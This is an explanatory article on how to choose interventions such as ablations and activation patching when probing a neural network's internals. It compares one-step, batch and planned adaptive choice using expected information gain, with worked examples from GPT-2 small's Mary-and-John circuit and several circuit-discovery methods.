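# Choosing Interventions on a Neural Network: One at a Time or Planned in Sequence

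## Interventions on a network and the problem of choosing them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal components. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. Much of the testing consists of interventions, in which a researcher deliberately changes an internal activation (one of the numbers the network computes between input and output) during a run and observes the effect on the output.

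A single intervention takes little computation, but even a small model allows far more interventions than anyone will run, especially when two or more components can change in the same run. Researchers therefore have to choose. They can run whichever intervention looks most informative, see the result and choose again. Or they can plan several ahead, which takes more computation and may or may not be worth it. The theory of such choices comes from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that studies which data are worth collecting.

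### One sentence in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is much studied because it is tiny by present standards. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". To measure the strength of this prediction, researchers subtract the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary", where a logit is the score the model assigns to a possible next word. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this kind, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

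The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all. An attention head carries information from earlier positions in the text to a later one, and its attention weights set how much comes from each position. All the heads read from and write to a shared running sum called the residual stream, and the model's last step computes the logits from it.

A circuit is the set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out a given behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary-and-John task has 26 heads. Some signal that "John" occurs twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), use that signal to make later heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

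Most of the evidence for this account came from interventions. The crudest kind is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zeros, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on a head's usual output as a constant. They instead used averages over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. Such an average removes the information about which name a head is carrying but keeps the information that it is carrying a name.

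Activation patching is more selective than ablation because it disturbs only what differs between two prompts, rather than everything a component was carrying. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the original sentence and a copy in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on the copy and saves its activations, then runs it on the original while overwriting one component's output with the saved value. If the answer shifts towards "John", that component carries information about who gave the drink.

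Software overwrites activations through hooks, small pieces of code that intercept an activation during a run and replace its value. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, used a toolkit of this type to patch the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time. Patching any of the three name movers that Wang and colleagues had reported (heads 9 and 6 in layer 9, head 0 in layer 10) lowered the score more than patching any other head, which replicates the earlier finding. However, ablating all three together barely changed the score, which suggests that other components can compensate for them.

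Heads are convenient units because the architecture already separates them, but they are poor units of explanation. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, single heads, like single neurons, tend to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a unit of a network's internal activity that the researcher treats as one item to intervene on. It is usually a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, or by a transcoder, which does something similar for the step from a layer's input to its output. Ablating a feature means resetting its coefficient in that sum. According to *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), resetting the coefficient to zero usually gives much the same result as resetting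 it to its average, because most features are inactive on any given input.

A joint intervention changes two or more components in the same run. The menu is the list of all the interventions, single or joint, that the experimenter may pick from, and *n* is its size. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) patched all 144 heads and all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, at the last word of the prompt, on 2,048 pairs of prompts, which took about 21 million swaps. No head or pair switched the answer more than 90% of the time, but a set of three did. GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three, and the paper used a rule of thumb to choose which to try, searching only among the 14 heads with the largest individual effects. Menus of features can be much larger, since 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs.

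### Hypotheses, bits and expected gain

Suppose that exactly one of four features marks "John" as the repeated name, and a researcher wants to know which. There are four hypotheses, one for each feature. Before intervening, the researcher gives them prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, favouring feature 1 perhaps because it is very active at the second "John". After seeing a result, the researcher updates these to posterior probabilities. The researcher's current probabilities at any stage are called the belief state.

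Entropy puts a number on how unsettled a belief state is. For hypotheses $\theta$ with probabilities $p(\theta)$ it is

$$S = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\log_2 p(\theta),$$

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, four equally likely hypotheses have two, and certainty has zero. The researcher's prior comes to 1.75 bits.

The researcher can ablate features 1 and 2 jointly in the same run, feature 1 alone, or feature 3 alone. Assume for simplicity that the score drops whenever the ablation includes the right feature and otherwise stays the same, although real results are much noisier. If the joint ablation lowers the score, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of that result under the hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The probabilities of features 3 and 4 fall to zero, those of features 1 and 2 rise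 to 2/3 and 1/3, and 0.92 bits of uncertainty remain. If the score stays the same, features 3 and 4 each have probability 1/2, and one bit remains. The first result has probability 3/4 and the second 1/4, so the expected remaining uncertainty is 0.94 bits, which is 0.81 fewer than at the start.

That average reduction is the expected information gain. For an intervention $a$ with possible outcomes $y$,

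$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = \sum_\theta \sum_y p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid\theta,a)}{p(y\mid a)},$$

where $p(y\mid a)$ is the probability of the outcome averaged over all the hypotheses. The right-hand side is the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome, a measure of how much knowing either one says about the other. When each hypothesis predicts its outcome with certainty, as here, the gain is simply the entropy of the outcome. An intervention with two possible outcomes can therefore never bring more than one bit, and it brings the full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely.

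| Intervention | Score drops if the right feature is | Probability of a drop | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate 1 and 2 together | 1 or 2 | 3/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Ablate 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Ablate 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.54 bits |

Lindley (1956) introduced the measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. He based it on Claude Shannon's theory of communication and meant it for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, recount how José Bernardo later justified it with decision theory. Bernardo argued in 1979 that reporting one's probabilities is itself a decision. If the reward for a report favours honesty and depends only on the probability given to the truth, the reward has to be logarithmic, and Lindley's measure follows.

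Expected gain is never negative, but it is an average, and a single surprising result can leave the researcher less sure than before. A researcher who assigns 90% probability to one hypothesis and 5% to each of two others has 0.57 bits of uncertainty. A result that rules out the most likely hypothesis raises the uncertainty to one bit.

The formula also shows when an intervention is worthless. A hypothesis is worth testing only if it predicts what some intervention will do, and if two hypotheses predict the same outcomes for every available intervention, no result can separate them, however different their circuits look. This happens in practice. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a standard circuit-finding algorithm on one copying task in five language models, varying how common the words in the prompts were, and got 75 circuits. The circuits from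 different word frequencies had different connections, but tests found no reliable evidence that they computed anything different.

### Four ways of choosing

Give the researcher in the invented case enough time for two interventions.

One-step choice, which statisticians also call greedy or myopic, picks the intervention with the highest expected gain now and ignores later ones. Huan and colleagues describe the full loop, which is to choose the best next experiment, run it, update the prior to a posterior, and repeat. *Active Inference with People* (2026) sets up the same loop for adaptive experiments on human participants. In our example, one-step choice begins by ablating feature 1, for an expected gain of one bit. Half the time the score drops and the search is over. Otherwise features 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The joint ablation comes next because, with feature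 1 ruled out, it tests feature 2 alone and has an expected gain of another bit. If the score still does not drop, the researcher has no interventions left and cannot tell feature 3 from feature 4. This happens a quarter of the time, and the expected total gain is 1.5 bits.

A batch is a set of interventions chosen before any result is seen. It suits a laboratory that wants to run everything in parallel overnight. The best batch of two is the same pair of interventions, ablating feature 1 and ablating features 1 and 2 together, and it also yields 1.5 bits. Huan and colleagues write that a batch allows for coordination among the experiments but "no feedback".

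An adaptive policy is a rule that chooses each intervention based on the results so far. One-step choice is an adaptive policy, but a better one for this budget starts with the joint ablation, then ablates feature 1 if the score drops and feature 3 if it doesn't. This policy always finds the right feature, which gives the full 1.75 bits. No batch of two interventions can match it, because the second intervention must depend on the first result.

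To find that rule, the researcher has to look past the next result. The planning horizon, *H*, is the number of future interventions considered when choosing the next one, so one-step choice has a horizon of one. With a horizon of two, an intervention's value is its own expected gain plus the average gain of the best follow-up to each of its possible results. The joint ablation scores 0.81 + 0.94 = 1.75 bits, ablating feature 1 scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and ablating feature 3 scores 0.54 + 0.86, about 1.41. The best first intervention is now the joint ablation, whereas one-step choice would pick feature 1. The gains can be added because expected information obeys a chain rule: the gains from successive experiments, each measured from the belief state before it, sum to the expected gain of the whole sequence.

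The horizon *H* can be shorter than the budget. A researcher with a budget of fifty interventions can plan two ahead, run the first, and then plan two ahead again. Few would plan all fifty at once, because the number of sequences to compare grows as *n* to the power *H*.

### Each run starts from the unchanged network

Planning ahead matters in many laboratories because experiments change physical conditions as well as what the experimenter knows. Huan and colleagues divide the state of a sequential experiment into a belief state and a physical state, such as the position of a mobile sensor. The sensor starts each move from the site of its last measurement, so a short-sighted first move can leave it badly placed for later measurements. Surgery on an animal's brain is a more severe case because the experimenter cannot restore the tissue.

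A network under ablation or patching has no such memory. The hook changes activations during one run but leaves the weights alone, so each run starts from the same network unless a researcher retrains the model or saves an edit to its weights between runs. A sequence of interventions therefore changes only the experimenter's belief state. In the notation above, the probability of an outcome depends only on the hypothesis and the current intervention, not on earlier runs, provided the hypothesis covers whatever the results have in common.

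The same interventions with the same results therefore lead to the same posterior in any order, so a researcher who can run every available intervention will end up knowing the same things whatever the order. No intervention prevents the researcher from running another, and none can prepare the network for another. If two features matter only in combination, ablating each separately will not reveal it. The researcher needs to ablate both together, which counts as a separate intervention.

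Looking ahead can then help only when the researcher can use an early result to choose a later intervention, and when running every intervention is impossible or impractical. In the invented case, starting with the joint ablation works better because its result determines the follow-up and the budget allows only two interventions. If a third is allowed, one-step choice also always finds the right feature, and it takes 1.75 interventions on average, while the plan that starts with the joint ablation always takes two. A researcher who has no fixed limit and wants to use the fewest interventions on average should prefer the one-step order.

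Differences in how much compute interventions need can change the choice in the same way, since an informative first intervention may be a poor choice if one that needs less compute would have made it unnecessary. These differences can be large. In language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues needed about a thousand runs to establish, at a set error rate, that no single head of a model was enough to switch its answer. In the models where they also ruled out every pair of heads, they needed between 100,000 and 300,000 runs to do so.

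## Stating the problem: hypotheses, menu, predictions and price

The invented case with four features included everything the calculation needed. On a real network, the researcher has to supply a list of candidate explanations, a menu of interventions, the outcome each candidate predicts for each intervention, and the price of a run. A mistake in any of these carries through to every choice computed from them.

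### Candidates and the menu

Candidates usually come from a quick estimate of which components matter. The most common is attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would measure. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when an activation changes slightly. If a component's activation is $h$ on the original prompt and $h'$ on the altered copy, patching measures the actual change in the score $M$, and attribution patching approximates it by a straight line:

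$$\Delta = M(h') - M(h) \approx (h'-h)\cdot\nabla_h M(h).$$

One backward pass, which runs through the network from output to input, gives the gradient for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that the total computation is two forward passes (ordinary runs from input to output) and one backward pass per pair of prompts, regardless of the number of components.

A researcher can get one candidate circuit by scoring the connections between a model's components, often called edges, and keeping the highest-scoring ones. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) produced ten candidates for each question they put to a model, by scoring the edges on the question and on nine paraphrases. They then kept the circuit that best reproduced the model's behaviour. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, circuits of 5,000 edges chosen this way reached an average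 faithfulness of 0.6 on multiple-choice exam questions, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's score. Circuits scored on the question alone needed 200,000 edges to do as well. A researcher who needs a list of hypotheses could start from all ten circuits.

Such candidates can look very different. For one Mary-and-John sentence in GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each, and only 66 edges appeared in all seven. Some of the differences may mean nothing. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, in a copying task, even repeated extractions with words of the same frequency gave different edges, and they suggest keeping the edges that appear in most extractions. Listing variants that make the same predictions as separate hypotheses would split the probability among them, so it is better to merge them into one entry.

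The size of the menu depends on the units. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 32,491 edges by Wu and Barez's count. Kramár and colleagues treat each neuron at each position as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

For patching, the menu also has to specify the altered prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that this prompt largely defines the task. If the altered prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment examines how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it chooses between Mary and John. In Wu and Barez's example of multiple-choice questions, relabelling the options from letters to numbers mostly picks out edges that match labels, whereas replacing the question with a generic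 one picks out edges that relate the question to the options.

### Predictions and price

In the invented case each hypothesis predicted its outcomes with certainty. On a real network the same ablation has different effects on different prompts, so a prediction has to be a probability. Suppose that on any one prompt the score drops 90% of the time when the ablation includes the right feature, and 10% of the time when it does not. The researcher can then write all the predictions as a table of probabilities of a drop:

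| If the right feature is | Ablate 1 and 2 together | Ablate 1 | Ablate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The researcher can estimate the error rates by running a few interventions on many prompts and measuring how much the results vary. With noise of this size, the expected information gain from ablating feature 1 falls from one bit to 0.53 bits. Repeating the ablation on three prompts and taking the majority result raises it to 0.82 bits, but requires three times as many runs.

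That calculation assumes that the prompts vary independently, and they may not. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines the effect of ablating an edge as the average change in score over a distribution of prompts, so the effect can change with the distribution. Sun split addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand and ranked the edges of Google's Gemma-2-2B separately for each group. No two groups gave the same ranking. The groups fell into roughly five families, such as sums with equally long operands and sums with a longer first operand. A researcher who draws every prompt from one family may get very consistent results that do not hold for the others. Adding more prompts of the same kind won't fix this, so researchers need to state which prompts their hypotheses cover.

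Joint interventions require their own predictions because, as Wu and Barez note, corrupting two edges in the same run need not change the score by the sum of their separate effects. A hypothesis that lists the important components but not how they combine therefore makes no definite prediction for a pair.

The compute needed for interventions is usually measured in forward passes. Activation patching takes one pass for each intervention, plus one on each of the two prompts in a pair. Patching 144 heads one at a time on 100 pairs of prompts therefore takes 14,600 passes. It also helps to state what counts as one intervention. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026), a theoretical paper on causal models, treats an experiment as a choice of which variables to fix and at what values, and its outcome as the full distribution of results. One experiment in this sense may need many samples, so a method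 that needs few interventions may still need many runs.

### When the true explanation is missing

Suppose the right feature is feature 5, which is not on the researcher's list. The researcher runs all three interventions on each of two prompts, and the score never drops, which happens about half the time at these error rates. Bayes' rule can divide the probability only among the four listed features, and it now gives feature 4 a probability of 96%. The researcher has never ablated feature 4, and its probability is high because the evidence counts against the other three.

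Choosing interventions by expected gain does not correct the mistake. Ablating feature 5 would reveal it, but all four hypotheses predict the same result for that ablation, so its expected gain is zero. Ablating feature 4 would also help, but its expected gain is under 0.1 bits because the researcher is already almost sure of the answer.

One remedy is to list "some other feature" as a fifth hypothesis. Its row in the table would be the same as feature 4's, so the existing menu could never separate the two. If they started equally likely, they would remain so after the six runs, and ablating feature 4 would provide about half a bit of information. Such an entry is hard to write for a real network because "something else" could fit almost any result. Researchers also need checks for a missing hypothesis.

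### Sweeps, ACDC and gradients

Researchers often intervene without calculating how much information each intervention would provide. The simplest such procedure is a full sweep, which patches every component once. Sweeping the attention heads of GPT-2 small is so quick that there is little reason to choose among them, but sweeping Chinchilla's neurons would take billions of forward passes for each pair of prompts. A full sweep also leaves out joint interventions, because it patches components one at a time.

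*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works on edges. The algorithm, as described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it replaces the edge's activation with the one from the altered prompt and measures how much the model's output changes. If the change is below a preset threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently and goes on to the next.

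ACDC's later tests depend on earlier results, since every removal changes the network on which they run. But it tests edges in a fixed order, regardless of how much each test is likely to reveal. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that the order in which ACDC goes through a component's inputs significantly affects how well it identifies circuits. One possible cause is redundancy. If either of two edges can do the job, removing the first has little effect, so ACDC drops it, and the second then looks essential. Testing them in the reverse order would keep the first edge instead.

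Attribution patching avoids testing edges one by one. Wu and Barez timed both approaches on a single Mary-and-John query in GPT-2 Large, a bigger version of GPT-2 small. ACDC took about five hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU because it needs two forward passes per edge. Two attribution methods, EAP and EAP-IG, took less than 10 seconds each. EAP applies the straight-line estimate to edges, and EAP-IG averages the gradient over several inputs between the original and the altered prompt.

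Those times are for explaining one answer, so five hours is too long for anyone who wants to explain many. A researcher who wants one circuit for a whole task might accept the wait. The times also don't show which method finds the better circuit. Mueller and colleagues compared methods across four tasks and five models, and attribution methods were among the best at locating circuits, along with methods that use gradient descent to learn which parts to mask. But scores from a single prompt are noisier. For Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez found that 1,000-edge circuits chosen using scores from one sentence recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, compared with about 65% for a circuit chosen using scores from the whole dataset.

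### What a shortlist can drop

Gradient scores can also shrink the menu for a more careful method. Kramár and colleagues rank all components by estimated effect, then run the actual patches, starting from the top. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) similarly keeps the 4,096 transcoder features with the most influence on later parts of the network, then prunes to the smallest graph that retains 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence. Shortlisting helps most with joint interventions, because 4,096 features form about 8.4 million pairs, while 100 features form only 4,950.

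Real patching soon reveals when a component's effect was overestimated. Underestimates are a bigger problem because the researcher may never patch the components involved. Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes of underestimates. One is saturation, which occurs when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position. A small change in the head's input then barely moves the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if the full swap would redirect the head. The other is cancellation, which can occur when a component raises the metric by one route and lowers it by another. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the overall estimate far too small.

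The corrected method recalculates the attention weights exactly, which takes less than two extra forward passes. It also repeats the backward pass once per layer with that layer's contribution blocked. In tests on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 12 billion parameters, the corrections reduced the number of important components that the ranking missed, but it may still miss some.

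*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from the Mary-and-John task, where head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small helps detect the repeated name. The head ranks 7th by actual patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. A shortlist of the top 20 heads by attribution patching would leave it out. Adding a term for how the gradient changes during the swap moves the head up to 12th.

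Zhang and Wang also use the relative size of that term to flag doubtful estimates. On Pythia-410M, their recommended threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were that far off. They describe a related method, Guided-AP, which actually patches a few components and uses the errors in their scores to correct the rest. This is close to what a Bayesian design requires, because researchers can use a score to set a prior probability only if they know how wrong such scores tend to be.

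Simplifying the network before scoring also hides the influence of some features. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* holds attention patterns fixed so that the remaining effects are linear. A feature that acts only by changing where later heads attend then has no measured influence. The S-inhibition heads in the Mary-and-John circuit work this way, so a feature that carries their signal could be left off the list.

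Kramár and colleagues describe a way to check whether a shortlist has missed components with large effects. The researcher patches random subsets of the components left off the list, then compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with the average effect of subsets that don't. This gives an upper confidence bound on the largest single effect left out. But the method assumes that effects roughly add up, which is a poor assumption for backups such as those that seem to compensate when the name movers are removed. A backup may do almost nothing when patched alone but still matter once other components are disabled. Ranking components by their single effects can therefore exclude some of the ones that matter most for joint interventions.

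### Regression on recorded activations

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits without intervening. Its method, CircuitLasso, runs the model once on each of many prompts and records the activations. It then predicts each later component from the earlier ones by linear regression, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The nonzero coefficients are the proposed edges. The method needs no backward passes, which makes it attractive for sparse features, where the number of possible edges is very large.

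Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 small transformers with known circuits. Its circuits differed from the true ones by 3.16 edges on average, against 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. It took 16 seconds per case, against 49 for EAP-IG and 34 for EAP. It was therefore about three times as fast at most, but EAP and EAP-IG are already fast because they use gradients in place of separate interventions. The speedup was larger on sparse features. CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to find gender-related features in Gemma-2-9B that a classifier of professions should ignore, against 908 for SHIFT, an intervention-based method. Neither figure includes the time people spent interpreting the features.

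Missed edges made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors on the small transformers, so a candidate list built from it may well be incomplete. CircuitLasso can also return edges that are not causal, because two features may be active together without one driving the other. In GPT-2 small, the regression linked a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. Yin and colleagues consider the link spurious and think it probably arose because the two often occur in the same sentence. Ablating the hunger feature and checking whether the "-self" feature changes would test the link directly.

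## Choosing the next intervention one step ahead

Once the researcher has hypotheses, a menu and a table of predictions, one-step choice is a short loop:

1. Compute the expected information gain of every intervention on the menu from the current probabilities.
2. Run the intervention with the highest gain.
3. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
4. Stop if the surviving hypotheses agree about everything on the menu or if the budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 1.

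Noisy results never rule out a hypothesis completely, so the researcher needs a stopping threshold, such as one hypothesis reaching 95% probability or the best available gain falling below 0.05 bits. If some interventions need more compute than others, the researcher can rank them by gain per unit of compute. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) includes this variant in its analysis of greedy rules.

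Each gain is a sum with one term for every combination of hypothesis and outcome, so scoring all *n* interventions on the menu takes about *n* × outcomes × hypotheses operations per step. If there are 10,000 features, each serving as one hypothesis and one single ablation on the menu, and each ablation has two possible outcomes, that is 200 million operations. Adding the 50 million pairs of features to the menu raises the total to about a trillion.

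Huan and colleagues note that experimental design presumes such calculations are worth doing, for example because they take far fewer resources than the experiments. That assumption is usually reasonable in a laboratory, but one experiment on a network may be a single forward pass. A trillion operations is enough for roughly two hundred forward passes of GPT-2 small on a short sentence, so scoring every pair at every step is worthwhile only if it saves more runs than that.

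### Eight features and a richer menu

Suppose that exactly one of eight features carries a behaviour, with each equally likely to be the one. Suppose also that ablating a set of features lowers the score if the set includes that feature and otherwise leaves the score unchanged.

Ablating one feature lowers the score with probability 1/8, so the result provides 0.54 bits of information on average. A researcher who ablates one feature at a time needs between one and seven runs. Seven are enough because, if none of the first seven features is the carrier, the eighth must be. The average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7)/8 = 4.375 runs.

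Ablating four features together lowers the score with probability 1/2, so the result gives one bit of information. Four candidates remain either way. A second joint ablation can reduce these to two, and a third run can reduce them to one, so three runs are always enough.

Planning further ahead would not have helped the researcher who could ablate only one feature at a time. The eight features are interchangeable, so every order of single ablations takes 4.375 runs on average, even one planned seven steps ahead. When joint ablations are also available, choosing one step ahead takes three runs. The difference grows with the number of features. With 1,000 features, single ablations take about 500 runs on average, while repeated halving takes at most ten.

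Three joint ablations are enough to tell the eight features apart. Ablating features 1, 2, 3 and 4 together, then 1, 2, 5 and 6, then 1, 3, 5 and 7 gives each feature a different pattern of drops in the score. For example, the score drops all three times if feature 1 is responsible, and never if feature 8 is. The researcher can choose all three ablations in advance and run them as a batch.

If either assumption fails, the ablations can point to the wrong feature. If the behaviour needs features 2 and 7 together, ablating either one lowers the score, so all three joint ablations lower it and the pattern points to feature 1. If features 2 and 7 are backups for each other, the score drops only when both are missing, so none of the three ablations lowers it and the pattern points to feature 8. One more run, ablating only the supposed carrier, would reveal either mistake.

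Ablating many features at once is also less likely to give a clean result, because it disturbs more of the network. With the error rates from the earlier table (the score drops 90% of the time when the carrier is in the ablated set and 10% when it isn't), ablating one feature gives 0.25 bits of information and ablating four gives 0.53. But if ablating four features lowered the score 40% of the time even without the carrier, the gain would fall to 0.21 bits, and ablating one feature would be better. Researchers should therefore measure error rates for joint ablations separately.

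### When one-step choice is close to the best

With the richer menu of the eight-feature case, choosing one step ahead does as well as any policy can. In the earlier case, with four features and a budget of two, it gained 1.5 bits while a better plan gained 1.75. Golovin and Krause show how much a greedy rule can lose in general, provided the quantity it maximises has diminishing returns.

Their condition is adaptive submodularity. Write $\psi$ for the results so far, $\psi'$ for the same results plus some later ones, and $\Delta(a\mid\psi)$ for the expected benefit of running intervention $a$ after $\psi$. The condition is

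$$\Delta(a\mid\psi)\;\ge\;\Delta(a\mid\psi')$$

for every intervention not yet run and every possible set of later results. In words, waiting never makes an intervention more valuable, whatever the researcher learns in the meantime. If, in addition, no intervention has a negative expected benefit, the greedy policy achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best adaptive policy with the same number of steps.

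Suppose the best policy has *k* steps. Switching to it now could add at most *k* times the largest benefit currently available, because no benefit grows later. A greedy step takes that largest benefit, so on average it closes at least $1/k$ of the gap to the best policy's value. After *k* steps, at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original gap remains, which is less than $1/e$. Taking twice as many greedy steps raises the guarantee to 86% of the best policy's value.

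For a search among hypotheses, Golovin and Krause measure benefit by the total prior probability of the hypotheses that the results have ruled out. Among the remaining hypotheses, let $A$ be the total prior probability of those that predict a drop and $B$ the total for the rest. With clean results, the intervention rules out $2AB/(A+B)$ on average. Ruling out more hypotheses can only make $A$ and $B$ smaller, which reduces this benefit, so the condition holds. In the four-feature case, one-step choice rules out 0.625 of the prior probability on average and the best plan rules out 0.656. One-step choice therefore achieves 95% of the best plan's benefit, well above the guaranteed 63%.

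Expected information gain does not always meet the condition, as the four-feature case shows. At first, ablating feature 3 has an expected gain of 0.54 bits. After a joint ablation of features 1 and 2 leaves the score unchanged, only features 3 and 4 remain, and the expected gain from ablating feature 3 rises to 1 bit. The benefit of the same ablation falls from 0.22 to 0.125, however, when measured by the prior probability ruled out. The measures differ because Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the surviving hypotheses, so two hypotheses that were unlikely at first each rise to 50%.

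The information gain does fall when averaged over the results of the joint ablation. A drop, which has probability 3/4, makes ablating feature 3 uninformative, so its average gain afterwards is 0.25 bits. This weaker property is enough for a batch, but an adaptive policy needs the stronger condition. If the outcomes are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, a researcher who builds a batch by always adding the intervention that brings the most new information gets at least 63% of the information in the best batch of that size.

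In the common case of two clean outcomes, both measures select the same interventions, because both favour the one that splits the remaining probability most evenly. The guarantee for probability ruled out then also applies to one-step choice by information gain, although no such guarantee follows for the number of bits gained.

Golovin and Krause also bound the number of runs needed to find the right hypothesis. If the least likely hypothesis has prior probability $p_{\min}$, the greedy rule takes on average at most $(\ln(1/p_{\min})+1)^2$ times as many runs as the best policy. For eight equally likely features the factor is about 9.5, which gives a bound of 28 runs for a task that takes three, so the bound is useless for small problems. It is more informative for long lists. For 10,000 equally likely hypotheses the factor is about 104, so if fourteen runs that each halve the list are enough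 to find the right one, the bound is around 1,460 runs. Golovin and Krause acknowledge that earlier analyses gave a bound that grows with the logarithm rather than its square.

These results assume that each intervention has one fixed result, which fits a network in that the same ablation on the same prompt always gives the same output. But they also assume that the hypotheses predict that result without error, which they rarely do when effects vary between prompts. Golovin and Krause mention that with this kind of persistent noise, the natural objective may lack diminishing returns, while a suitably chosen substitute has them. Requiring diminishing returns also rules out synergies between interventions, such as two results that are informative only in combination.

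A wrong prior weakens the guarantee but doesn't eliminate it. If the prior gives each hypothesis between half and twice its correct probability, the guaranteed share falls from 63% to 22%. Priors based on attribution scores can easily have larger errors than that.

Diminishing returns also make it unnecessary to rescore the whole menu at each step, because an intervention's old score is an upper limit on its new one. The researcher can rescore from the top of the old ranking and stop as soon as a new score exceeds all the old scores below it. Golovin and Krause found this 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor-selection problems. The shortcut is safe when interventions are scored by the prior probability they rule out, but with information gain it can miss the best one. It could miss feature 3, for example, whose old score of 0.54 bits had become too low.

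### Other ways to score an intervention

In 1967 George Box and William Hill proposed choosing the experiment that best separates pairs of rival hypotheses, weighting each pair by the product of the two probabilities. Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, shows that this score takes a very simple form when the result is a single number with the same amount of Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise under every hypothesis. If hypothesis $h$ has probability $p_h$ and predicts the value $m_h(a)$ for intervention $a$, the score is proportional to the variance of the predictions:

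$$V(a)=\sum_h p_h\,\bigl(m_h(a)-\mu(a)\bigr)^2=\sum_{h<h'}p_h\,p_{h'}\,\bigl(m_h(a)-m_{h'}(a)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the average prediction. The second form shows which disagreement accounts for the score. In Guo's example, three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predict results of 0.15, 0.75 and 0.40. The first two account for 80% of the score, so the experiment is mainly a test between them.

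This suits effects such as a change in logit difference, where the size of the predicted change matters as well as its direction. When predictions differ by little compared with the noise, variance and information gain rank interventions in the same order, but they can disagree when the differences are large. Suppose the noise is tiny. For one ablation, a hypothesis with 10% probability predicts that the logit difference falls by 10, and all the others predict no change. For a second ablation, hypotheses with a combined probability of 50% predict a fall of 4, and the rest predict no change. The first ablation has the higher variance, 9 against 4, but the second has the higher expected information gain, 1 bit against 0.47. Once two predictions are far enough apart to distinguish, moving them further apart increases the variance but adds no information.

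Guo compared the scores on synthetic problems with five hypotheses, ten possible experiments and a budget of four. When the predictions were accurate, variance and information gain both found the right hypothesis every time, and random choice found it 96% of the time. Guo then added random errors to the predictions:

| Rule | Accurate predictions | Errors with standard deviation 0.5 | Errors with standard deviation 1 |
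|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100% | 94.3% | 65.4% |
| Information gain | 100% | 94.1% | 64.6% |
| Confirmation-first | 99.7% | 91.1% | 63.8% |
| Random | 95.9% | 75.3% | 50.3% |

The differences between variance and information gain are too small to be meaningful. Poor predictions did far more harm than the choice between these two scores, so a researcher's effort is probably better spent improving the table of predictions.

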